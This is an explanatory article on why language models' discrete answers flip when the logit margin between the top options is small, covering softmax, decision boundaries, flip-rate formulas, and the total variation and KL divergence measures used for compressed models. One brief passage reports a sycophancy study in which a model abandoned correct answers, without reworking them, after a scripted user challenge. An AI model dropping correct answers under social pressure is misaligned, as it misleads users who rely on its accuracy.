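# Why language models' discrete answers flip when probabilities near a decision boundary shift slightly

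## How does a language model's probability distribution become one answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one of them, and repeats the calculation. Chatbots work this way, and people also use the same programs as classifiers, for example to judge whether a message is safe or to pick the correct option out of four on an exam-style benchmark. The answer is a single word, but it depends on continuous scores. These scores shift smoothly when something in the input or the computation changes, while the word either stays the same or changes to another. When two words have almost equal scores, a very small shift is enough to change the answer.

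A flip, meaning a change of answer on the same question, can therefore happen because minor noise tips a near-tie or because a large change in the scores overturns an answer that was well ahead. Both look the same in the answers, so they can only be distinguished by checking the scores.

### From a prompt to probabilities

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For the open model Qwen3 that list has 151,936 entries, as Liang, Wu and colleagues note in *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), a preprint on the geometry of model decisions. The layers of the network turn the prompt into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer then computes one unnormalised score, a logit, for every token i in the vocabulary:

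z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i and b_i are numbers that training has fixed for that token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

The division makes the V probabilities sum to one. The divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's, leaving p_i / p_j = e^(z_i − z_j). The gap between two tokens' logits therefore fixes the odds between them, however much probability the other tokens hold.

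The model produces an answer only when a selection rule picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as the temperature approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning built on fables, compares sampled answers with the most probable option only at temperature 1, because the two coincide at temperature 0. Over many identical queries, each sampled answer should appear about as often as its probability indicates, an approximation that *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) relies on. Under either rule, keeping the single answer and discarding the scores leaves a hard label.

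### Reading a label off the model

The simplest method is to read the answer from the text the model writes. Guard models, which screen messages for other systems, often work this way. Those built on the Llama Guard design write "safe" or "unsafe" as their first token. For many commercial models, this is the only method available. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, scores closed models from their text because their logits are unavailable.

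When the logits are available, an evaluator can ignore the generated text and compare a fixed set of options. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice tests, which is to choose the option letter with the highest next-token probability. An evaluator can instead score the full wording of each option by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. This sum penalizes long options, so *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) divides it by the number of tokens. The division can change which option wins. If a two-token option has a total of −3 and a four-token option has a total of −4, the shorter option has the higher total but the lower average (−1.5 against −1).

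A third procedure compares a probability with a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a moderation platform, applies softmax to just the two logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and returns "unsafe" when the probability of "unsafe" is at least τ, a threshold that the operator can adjust. A guard model that writes its verdict greedily has a fixed threshold of one half, since it chooses "unsafe" over "safe" exactly when "unsafe" has more than half of their combined probability. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model adapted to a local language context, also describes this fixed threshold and recovers a continuous score from the first token's log-probability.

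Normalising over only the answer options changes their probabilities but not the ratio between them. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) normalises over two label tokens, U for unsafe and S for safe, and keeps their full-vocabulary probabilities separately as a check. If U has 0.30 of the full distribution and S has 0.20, the two-label probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the odds remain 3 to 2. The other half of the full distribution lies on other tokens, and if one of them has 0.35, greedy decoding picks that token instead of either label.

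A model's answer can "flip" when only the method of reading it changes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer in the generated text. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, disagreement between the two ranged from 9.0% of items (Mixtral 8x7B) to 51.4% (Llama 2 7B Chat), and on opinion questions it reached 66.2%. Many replies opened with a refusal or a pleasantry such as "Sure", so the first token did not indicate an option. For the 7B Llama model, accuracy on MMLU was 41.0% by the text and 34.9% by the first token. These models are old, and the larger ones disagreed less, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, though disagreement remains possible.

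### The margin, and where the jump comes from

The margin is the logit gap between the leading option and the runner-up. With two options it is convenient to keep a sign. Let m be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no"; the answer is "yes" when m is positive and "no" when it is negative. Softmax over the two options gives "yes" the probability e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(z_yes) leaves

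p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at m = 0. Inverting it gives m = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Its slope is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The same change in the logits therefore changes the probability noticeably near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

| Probability of "yes" | Signed margin m | Slope p(1 − p) | Effect on p of a fall of 0.1 in m |
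|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −2.5 points |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.19 | −1.9 points |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | −0.5 points |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.1 points |

If the probability of "yes" on a question falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the signed margin goes from +0.04 to −0.04 and the greedy answer changes from "yes" to "no". If the probability on another question falls from 0.95 to 0.93, also by two percentage points, the change in logits is more than four times as large (0.36 against 0.08), but the greedy answer is still "yes". The margin on the second question would have to fall by 2.94 from its starting value to reverse the answer.

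If the same model samples at temperature 1, the expected number of "yes" answers in a hundred draws drops from 51 to 49 on the first question and from 95 to 93 on the second. The probabilities fall by the same amount in both cases, so the jump at one half under greedy decoding comes from the selection rule. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 multiplies the logit margin by ten, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes a fall from about 0.60 to 0.40 in the frequency of "yes". At 0.01 it is a fall from 0.98 to 0.02. The change gets steeper as the temperature approaches zero, and greedy decoding is the limit.

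For some questions, a model should give two answers nearly equal probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses contexts that imply definite odds, such as 98 in 197 for "red" and 99 in 197 for "blue". A model that matched these odds exactly would have a margin of 0.01 logits. Under greedy decoding it would answer "blue" every time, and the answer would not show how small the margin was.

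### The boundary nobody drew

The decision boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, at which the two leading options are tied. In the hidden state just before the last layer it has a simple shape. Setting the logits of "yes" and "no" equal gives

(w_yes − w_no) · h + (b_yes − b_no) = 0

which describes a flat surface. The left-hand side is the signed margin itself, so the margin is proportional to the distance between the hidden state and the surface. With more than two options the boundary is a patchwork of such flat pieces, one for each pair that can share the lead, as Liang and colleagues set out. Options further down the ranking have no influence until one of them reaches the top.

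Applying a threshold τ to the probability shifts the decision boundary without changing its shape. The boundary moves from the tie at m = 0 to m = ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With τ at 0.94, it lies at a margin of 2.75, so a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.93 changes the answer, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does not. How close an answer is to flipping therefore depends on the rule used to select it.

An operator chooses the threshold τ, but nobody chooses the boundary between answers when a model responds in words. Training adjusts the model to predict text, and the point at which "yes" and "no" tie is a by-product of what the model has learned about where those words occur. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how much depends on the choice of label words. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked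 "Canada" above "U.S. of A." Spellings of the same answer share a finite amount of probability, and the common spellings of the country's name received most of it, leaving little for the rare one.

They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a stock phrase without the question, which raises the scores of options that are merely rare. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the largest GPT-3 model answered 33.2% of questions correctly by raw probability and 58.0% after the correction. At least 24.8% of the answers therefore changed, although the model itself did not. On the easier ARC questions, also from school science, the correction lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. So neither the raw nor the corrected probabilities set the true boundary between answers.

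Capital letters and spaces can also affect which answer is selected. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* adds together the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, because a vocabulary can hold all four as separate tokens. Suppose that for a yes/no question, "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.15, "no" 0.35 and "No" 0.05. The most probable token is "no", but adding the spellings of each answer together makes "yes" more probable, by 0.45 to 0.40.

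*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot affect the choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the remaining 0.10 could all go to the runner-up without changing the result. If they have 0.12 and 0.05, the remaining 0.83 is larger than the gap, so the result could change.

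### Answers of several tokens

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For such answers, Liang and colleagues extend the definition of the boundary to the set of prompts where at least two sequences tie for the highest probability. They measure closeness to the boundary by the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the two most probable sequences, which is zero only on the boundary.

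Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. Qwen3's vocabulary and maximum length of 32,768 tokens allow about 10^169,790 sequences, and an exhaustive search for the two most probable would have to cover them all. The preprint instead samples K sequences and compares the two most probable among those. If the most probable sequence overall has probability P, then K independent draws miss it with probability (1 − P)^K. For P = 0.01 and a thousand draws, that is about 4 in 100,000. Long outputs can require far more draws. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the top sequences from Llama 3.1 8B had a mean probability of 5.86 × 10^−13, and a sequence with that probability appears about once in 1.7 trillion draws.

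The definition also assumes that the model returns its most probable whole sequence, but greedy decoding does not always do this. Suppose the first token of a verdict is "not" with probability 0.55 and "safe" with probability 0.45. After "not", the next token is "safe" (0.5), "clear" (0.3) or "relevant" (0.2); after "safe" as the first token, the answer ends with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "not safe", which has probability 0.275, even though the one-word answer "safe" has probability 0.405. Changing the temperature can also reorder whole sequences, contrary to the preprint's claim. At temperature 0.1, "not safe" has probability of about 0.88 and "safe" about 0.12. The claim does hold for single tokens, because dividing all logits by the same temperature cannot reorder them.

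Whether a greedily decoded answer flips therefore depends on how close the top tokens are at each step. Each step has its own margin, given the tokens already written. In the example above, the first step has a margin of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. A shift slightly larger than that makes "safe" the first word and reverses the verdict before the second token.

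## How many answers does a small shift change?

A disturbance to a model's computation, such as rounding its numbers more coarsely, shifts every logit. Whether an answer flips depends only on that item's logits and how far each one moved. The number of flips across a whole test also depends on how many items had small margins beforehand. With a few assumptions, a short calculation gives the expected number of flips.

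### The condition for a single flip

Call the leading option a, and let ε_i be the change in the logit of option i. Option j overtakes a exactly when

ε_j − ε_a > z_a − z_j

The left side is how much j's logit rises relative to the leader's, and the right side is the leader's original lead over j. The greedy answer flips when at least one competitor meets this condition. If the top options tie exactly, the software's tie-breaking rule decides. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the answer stays the same.

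A model might give options A, B and C logits of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7, a margin of 0.2 between the top two. If A falls by 0.1, B falls by 0.2 and C rises by 0.3, the new logits are 4.9, 4.6 and 5.0. A is now further ahead of B, the original runner-up, but C has gained 0.4 on A, more than the 0.3 that separated them, so the answer becomes C.

A competitor can gain at most the range of the changes on the leader, which is the largest ε minus the smallest. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token while the margin exceeds this range, as Wu and Xu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, a preprint on running the same model with different software. The range in the example is 0.5, so those changes could not have flipped any item with a margin above 0.5. An evaluator who knows only that no logit moved by more than δ needs a margin above 2δ to rule out a flip, because the leader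 may fall by δ while a competitor rises by δ.

Wu and Xu also tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They gave it 500 questions and compared its first token under several setups with a 32-bit reference. The median margin was 2.31 logits, and 39 questions had a margin below 0.25. Five setups with 16-bit numbers changed between 3 and 9 answers each, all among those 39. Storing the weights with 8 bits moved the most affected logit by 0.97 on average. This changed some answers with margins between 0.25 and 1, but none of the 376 with larger margins. A sixth 16-bit setup added rounding inside attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The most affected logit then moved by 2.07 on average and by 14.35 in the worst case, and 2.7% of the answers with margins of at least 1 changed.

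The guarantee is conservative because it allows for the most extreme changes across all 152,064 entries in the model's output, and these rarely fall on the two leading tokens. In three of the five milder 16-bit setups, the most affected logit moved by about 0.26 on average, which guarantees stability only for margins above roughly 0.5, but no answer with a margin above 0.25 changed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), another preprint, reports a similar pattern for a smaller model that processed inputs in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 flipped, all in the lowest band of logit gaps, which held 4.3% of the choices. No choice with a gap above 0.05 flipped, although the largest perturbation was 0.086.

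### From one item to the expected count

A small margin makes a flip possible, but many near-ties survive because the shift widens the lead or is too small to close it. To count the flips, consider first a shift that changes every margin by the same size d, up for some items and down for others. Only items with margins below d can flip. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of items per logit of margin just above a tie. The share of items with margins below d is then about ρd. If the shift is as likely to widen a lead as to narrow it, half of these items flip. Averaging over shifts of different sizes gives

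flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × (mean absolute shift in the margin)

According to Felicio's preprint *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), this formula requires shifts that are symmetric in sign, independent of the margin, and small compared with the spread of margins. On compressed models, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 in each of five text collections.

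The formula also gives the mean margin shift when the number of flips is known. In Wu and Xu's data, 39 of 500 margins lie below 0.25, a density of roughly 0.31 per logit. At that density, a mean shift of 0.1 logit should flip about 1.6% of the answers, or 8 of the 500. The three setups in the 16-bit format bfloat16 flipped 6, 7 and 9 answers, which corresponds to mean shifts of about 0.08 to 0.12 logit.

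### Gaussian noise, with an example

The probability that a particular item flips depends on how the shifts are distributed. Suppose the signed margin m changes by a random amount ε that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A positive m becomes negative when ε is below −m, and the same holds in reverse for a negative m. The probability of a flip is therefore

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

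where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An exact tie flips half the time. An item one σ from the boundary flips with probability 16%, at two σ it is 2.3%, and at three σ it is 0.13%. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, derive the formula for compressed reward models, which score candidate answers, though it overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 of their main settings.

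*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), a preprint, checks the shape of the curve in models that fill in many positions of a text at once. It recorded which choices flipped after 4-bit compression. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the half that the formula gives at a tie. Across all margins, the curve differed from the observed rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points in the first model and 0.8 in the second. The preprint fitted σ to the same flips, so the agreement does not show that the formula could have predicted the number of flips in advance.

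A hypothetical test has 10,000 yes/no questions whose signed margins are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 4 logits. The median distance from the boundary is 2.7 logits, not far from the 2.31 that Wu and Xu measured. The noise added to the margins has σ = 0.1.

The density formula needs two numbers:

- The density of signed margins at zero is 1 / (4√(2π)), or 0.0997 per logit. The unsigned margin counts items on both sides of the boundary, so ρ is twice that, 0.199.
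- The mean absolute value of the noise is σ√(2/π), or 0.080 logits.

Half their product is 0.0080, or 0.8%, so about 80 of the 10,000 answers flip.

The exact rate comes from averaging Φ(−|m|/σ) over all the questions, and a picture gives the result without an integral. Plot each question as a point, with m/s on the horizontal axis and ε/σ on the vertical axis. Both values are standard normal and independent, so the cloud of points is equally dense in every direction. The share of points in a wedge that starts at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by a full circle. A question flips when ε is opposite in sign to m and larger in size. These points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ/s), so

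flip rate = arctan(σ/s) / π

This gives 0.80% for σ = 0.1 and 7.8% for σ = 1. For σ = 1, the density formula gives 8.0%, which is slightly too high because the formula treats the density as constant when it declines away from zero.

With σ = 0.1, about 98% of the flips come from questions with margins below 0.2 logits, where "yes" has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. These questions make up 4% of the test, or about 400 questions, and roughly four in five keep their answer.

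### Near-ties and movement

The number of flips depends on how many questions lie near the boundary and how far their margins move. In the example, only the ratio σ/s matters, which is the noise divided by the spread of the margins. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, four times as many questions lie close to a tie, and the same noise of 0.1 flips 3.2% of the answers. Multiplying every logit by ten, noise included, would change none of these percentages. Shewale and colleagues use the same ratio to compare how fragile different models are.

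The share of answers that flip also depends on the mean of the signed margins. If the mean is 4 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 4, the model answers "yes" to most questions and fewer of them lie near the boundary. Noise of 0.1 then flips about 0.5% of the answers.

A shift flips an answer by changing the difference between two logits, and that difference can change much less than either logit does. If each logit receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the two noises have a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.045.

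In their preprint *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, Xiao and Cao (2026) show that an approximation can track exact values more closely and still flip more decisions. Vector search represents items as lists of numbers and finds the ones closest to a query. Rotating one set of vectors before compression raised the rank correlation between approximate and exact distances from 0.747 to 0.907, but the share of nearest-neighbour comparisons that came out wrong also rose, from 5.83% to 8.81%. The errors in the individual distances cancelled less when one distance was subtracted from another. This is not the whole cause, since Xiao and Cao attribute the extra flips to the errors' bias and scale together with the margins.

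### Shifts with a shared direction

Unlike random noise, a constant shift flips answers in only one direction. If every signed margin in the example rises by 0.1, questions with margins between −0.1 and 0 flip from "no" to "yes".

| Standard deviation of margins | Shift in the signed margin | Answers that flip | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Random, σ = 0.1 | 0.8% | About equal both ways |
| 4 | Random, σ = 1 | 7.8% | About equal both ways |
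| 1 | Random, σ = 0.1 | 3.2% | About equal both ways |
| 4 | Constant, +0.1 | 1.0% | All "no" to "yes" |
| 4 | Constant, +1 | 9.9% | All "no" to "yes" |

The constant shift of 0.1 flips slightly more answers than the noise because it moves every margin by 0.1, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves them by 0.08 on average. Small shifts of either kind flip the same number of answers if they move the margins by the same average amount. But the noise flips about 40 of 10,000 answers in each direction, so the number of "yes" answers hardly changes, while the constant shift adds about 100.

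Felicio tested whether shifts at near-tied positions were symmetric in 372 compressed or otherwise perturbed models. The median share of shifts that narrowed the leading token's lead was 50.4%, so the lead was about as likely to grow as to shrink. This does not rule out a constant push towards one word. A push towards "yes" widens the lead where "yes" is ahead and narrows it where "no" is ahead, so it would also narrow the lead about half the time.

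Some disturbances narrow the lead of whichever option is ahead. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a preprint on compressing a model that makes each decision in a single pass, compared the margin of the original winner before and after rounding the weights. The margin mainly shifted downward, with growing noise, rather than shrinking towards zero. If every lead in the worked example fell by 1 logit, all questions with margins below 1 would flip, about 20% of the test. A constant push of 1 logit towards "yes" flips only 9.9%, because it brings only the "no" answers closer to the boundary. When the winner has several competitors, noise alone can produce part of such a downward shift, because the highest of the competitors' scores tends to be higher with noise than without it.

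### Shifts that depend on the margin

*Sirius-Tiamat* also cites a proposal, based on 16 language models, that compression shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Like a higher temperature, proportional shrinking by itself never changes which option is ahead. In the worked example, shrinking every margin by 20% would move the margins by 0.64 logits on average, and using that figure in the density formula would wrongly predict that 6.4% of answers flip. The correct input is the mean shift among near-tied items, which here is almost zero. Felicio therefore measures the mean shift only at positions with a margin below 1.

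Shrinking the margins does make answers more vulnerable to other noise. If the margins in the example shrink by 20% and noise of 0.1 is then added, the flip rate is 1.0% instead of 0.8%.

Noise can also grow with the margin. If its standard deviation were always half the item's margin, every item would be two standard deviations from the boundary and would flip with probability 2.3%, however confident the original answer. Most flips would come from items that were not close to a tie. A single σ estimated from the whole test would predict too many flips near the boundary and too few far from it.

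### More than two contenders

The density formula counts only cases where the runner-up overtakes the leader. It is nearly exact for very small shifts, because a third option can win only if it is also close to the leader, and three-way near-ties are much rarer than two-way ones. Larger shifts allow more options to win. In Felicio's data, the original top two tokens changed places in a median of 92% of flips when only the smaller perturbations were counted, and 87% when somewhat larger ones were included. If three options are exactly tied, each wins a third of the time under independent noise of equal size, so the answer flips with probability two thirds instead of one half.

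These extra overtakes make the formula predict too few flips, while the decline in density away from zero makes it predict too many. Felicio found both effects, which partly offset each other, in the 42 combinations of model and text where the margins were precise enough to analyse.

The formula also treats margins as continuous, but low-precision logits take only discrete values. Felicio's bfloat16 logits fell on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, and a median of 1.16% of choices were exact ties. Even a tiny shift can break an exact tie, so for very small shifts the flip rate need not fall in proportion to the size of the shift.

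### A bound without a noise model

If nothing is known about the shape of the noise, it is still possible to limit the number of flips. Choose any threshold t. An item with a margin above t can flip only if its margin moves by more than t. Every flip is therefore either a close call or the result of a large error:

flip rate ≤ (share of items with margin ≤ t) + (share of items whose margin shifts by at least t)

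Xiao and Cao prove this for comparisons in vector search, but the argument doesn't depend on that setting. It still holds when errors are lopsided, grow with the margin, or occur mostly on near-ties. With several options, the second term must account for how much any other option gains on the leading one.

In the worked example with σ = 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 gives 6.0% close calls and 0.3% large errors, so at most 6.3% of answers can flip. The actual flip rate is 0.8%, about an eighth of that limit, because most close calls do not flip. Lowering the threshold counts fewer close calls but more large errors, and the limit is lowest, at about 6.1%, when the threshold is near 0.27.

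How quickly the bound falls as errors shrink depends on how margins are distributed near zero. In the three sets of vectors that Xiao and Cao examined, the share of margins below t grew roughly as t to the power 1.5 or 1.6, so margins became sparser toward zero. With a power of 1.5, errors a tenth as large would reduce the bound about 32-fold, ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor. In the language models Felicio studied, margins were densest at zero, so the share below t falls only about in proportion to t.

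Felicio proves a similar bound using probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, so it measures how much probability has moved from some tokens to others. The probability margin is the top token's probability minus the runner-up's, and another token must close it to take the top spot. A shift can lower the top token's probability by at most the total variation and raise another token's by at most the same amount, so a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin. If the top two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the total variation must be at least 0.01.

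For any probability margin h, this gives

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with probability margin below h) + 2 × (mean total variation) / h

The second term limits how many positions can have a total variation of h/2 or more, given the mean total variation. If 8% of positions have a probability margin below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, at most 18% of choices can flip. Flip rates in Felicio's compressed and perturbed models stayed well below the bound, at a median of 16% of it.

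## How is this sensitivity measured?

The density formula predicts flips from the margins and how far they move, but an evaluator can't observe either from a model's answers alone. A flip rate requires two sets of answers, and a margin requires the scores of the top two options from a single run. Total variation and KL divergence require nearly complete probability distributions from both versions of the model.

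### Counting flips

The flip rate can be measured for any model that returns text, and it includes changes that don't affect overall accuracy. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, a compressed model gets 50 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy is the same, but at least 10% of the answers have flipped. Studies that count only changes between right and wrong report a lower flip rate on multiple-choice tests, because they miss changes from one wrong option to another.

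A flip can also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a preprint, challenged the answers of eleven models with a scripted line from the user. One model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. A single flip rate counts both behaviours alike. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) therefore splits flips by direction. It studies judge models that label a response as leaning towards A, towards B or neither, and separately counts the cases where noisy text creates, removes or reverses a leaning. Its flip rate compares each judge's decision with its own decision on clean text, so it measures stability, not correctness.

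A flip rate also doesn't show whether the answers were close calls. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, the user's challenge had an effect several times larger near the boundary. But where the total effect was largest, about half of it came from questions the model had been certain about.

Low flip rates are also hard to measure precisely. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 500 questions produces five flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so one test could easily yield three flips and a similar test seven.

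### Margins from a single run

An evaluator can record the margin for every question, including those whose answers do not flip, before anyone alters the model. Log-probabilities are enough, since they give the same gap as logits. The distribution of margins shows how many answers a small shift could reverse, but not how far a given disturbance will move the margins. In Wu and Xu's data, the size of that movement differed from one 16-bit setup to another.

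Low-precision arithmetic distorts the margins near zero, which matter most. Felicio estimated the density of margins at zero by extrapolating from small margins. Because the bfloat16 grid leaves no margins between an exact tie and its first step, the estimate was negative in 50 of 54 combinations of model and text, which is impossible for a density. For the open model Gemma 3 4B, it was −0.012 per logit, compared with 0.097 when Felicio computed the output layer with 32-bit numbers.

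### Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved between tokens. KL divergence is instead the average log-ratio of the original model's probabilities p to the altered model's probabilities q, weighted by p:

KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and "no" gains the difference, the total variation is 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.0051, and the answer is still "yes". If "yes" falls to 0.45 instead, the total variation is 0.15, the KL divergence is 0.045, and the answer flips to "no". A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 has the same total variation and about twice the KL divergence, 0.094, but doesn't flip the answer. Neither measure can therefore identify which answers flipped, though their averages over many items can still indicate how many did.

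To compare two models fairly, an evaluator must give them the same text at every step. When each model generates its own text, one flipped token means that they predict all later tokens from different text. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding both models a fixed text and recording their next-token probabilities at each position.

In a preprint, Felicio used teacher forcing to test 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of change included rounding the weights, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise. The texts came from five collections of maths problems, exam questions and Wikipedia material. For each copy, Felicio compared the flip rate of the most probable token with the average total variation and average KL divergence.

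The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2% of next-token choices changed, whichever of the nine methods caused the shift. For a given model and text collection, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL, but the factor multiplying that root ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. At an average KL of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of choices would change, depending on the model and text.

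### Why KL needs a conversion and total variation does not

The square root arises because KL responds differently to small changes. Doubling a small change in the logits doubles the shift in every margin, and with it the expected number of flips. KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and can never be negative, so it starts from the bottom of a curve and grows with the square of the change. For two options and a small shift d in the margin,

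TV ≈ p(1 − p) × |d|

KL ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × d²

The hypothetical test of 10,000 yes/no questions, whose signed margins have a standard deviation of 4, shows the difference:

| Noise in the margin (σ) | Flip rate | Mean total variation | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80% | 0.0073 | 0.00046 |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.015 | 0.0018 |
| 0.4 | 3.2% | 0.029 | 0.0073 |

Each doubling of the noise doubles the flip rate and the total variation but quadruples KL, so the same improvement looks larger in KL than in flip rate. Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit quantization with models that their developers had trained to tolerate it. The training cut KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value under ordinary quantization, but it cut the flip rate only to between 0.55 and 0.77.

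The square root is hard to undo because the factor in front of it varies, mainly because evaluators average KL over all tokens before the root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in a second text 4% of the tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01. At each token, total variation is roughly proportional to the square root of that token's KL, and these roots average 0.1 in the first text and 0.02 in the second. The first text should have about five times as many flips, even though the average KL is the same.

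Felicio measured this concentration by taking the root of each token's KL, averaging the roots, and dividing by the root of the average KL. This ratio is 1 when all tokens have equal KL, and it falls as a few tokens account for more of the total. It was 0.38 for solutions to school maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and 0.75 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Differences in the ratio accounted for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion factor. Taking the root at each token before averaging would avoid the problem, but published reports usually give only the average KL.

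The flip rate and the average total variation need not be nearly equal, but a calculation with two options shows why they often are. If margins are spread evenly with density ρ, the average total variation is ρ times the mean absolute shift times the area under p(1 − p) for margins from zero upwards. That area equals the rise in p from ½ to 1, which is ½. The average total variation is therefore half of ρ times the mean absolute shift. This is also the density formula for the flip rate, so the ratio is exactly 1.

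Real distributions differ from this in two ways. Margins are sparser further from zero, which lowers the ratio of total variation to flips, and tokens outside the top two also move, which raises that ratio. In Felicio's data, the two effects largely cancelled. The table above has only two options, so only the first effect applies, and flips exceed total variation by about 9%.

### Comparing reports, and the failures on code

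Someone choosing between two compressed models often has only their published KL divergences, which may have been measured on different texts. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller KL divergence.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
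| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a reliable ranking within one model and text, and a much weaker one across reports.

Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on a new collection of Python code. Flips per unit of total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. Felicio had predicted that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common KL curve, but this failed in all eight models. Methods that removed half the weights spread their KL more evenly across the tokens than the others did, so their KL underestimated their flips. Felicio also predicted the KL conversion factor from how concentrated the divergence was, but this prediction missed its 15% tolerance in five models.

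Total variation did less well on three models from outside the original study. Its ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 checkpoints that ran on real low-precision software or came from published compressed releases. But on code, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio then predicted each model's flips on one text collection from its results on another. The median error was 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL. An 8-bit floating-point format remains untested because it produced invalid logits in 10 of 12 runs.

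Even an accurate count of changed tokens does not measure the effect on answers. Felicio removed weights from Gemma 3 4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. One version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Teacher forcing also does not measure how one changed token affects the rest of a freely generated answer.

### The noise floor

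All the measures that compare two runs can be above zero even when nothing of interest has changed. If 3% of answers flip after a change of wording, and 3% also flip when the evaluator reruns the original prompts, the flips are no evidence that the wording mattered. To measure this background difference, called the noise floor, an evaluator repeats the original condition with the same items, settings and software, and compares the two original runs in the same way as the original and altered runs.

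*Exact on Paper* (2026), a preprint on software shortcuts for running models, measured its floor, the flip rate without any shortcut, by sending the same requests in a different order. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, reordering changed whether an answer was correct in 5.9% to 6.3% of cases. Prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin alike, changed 5.3%, so it had no detectable effect beyond that of reordering. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the floor was 0.3% to 0.4%, so a floor measured on one test cannot be used for another. With software that made each result independent of the other requests being processed, reruns reproduced every text and the floor was zero.

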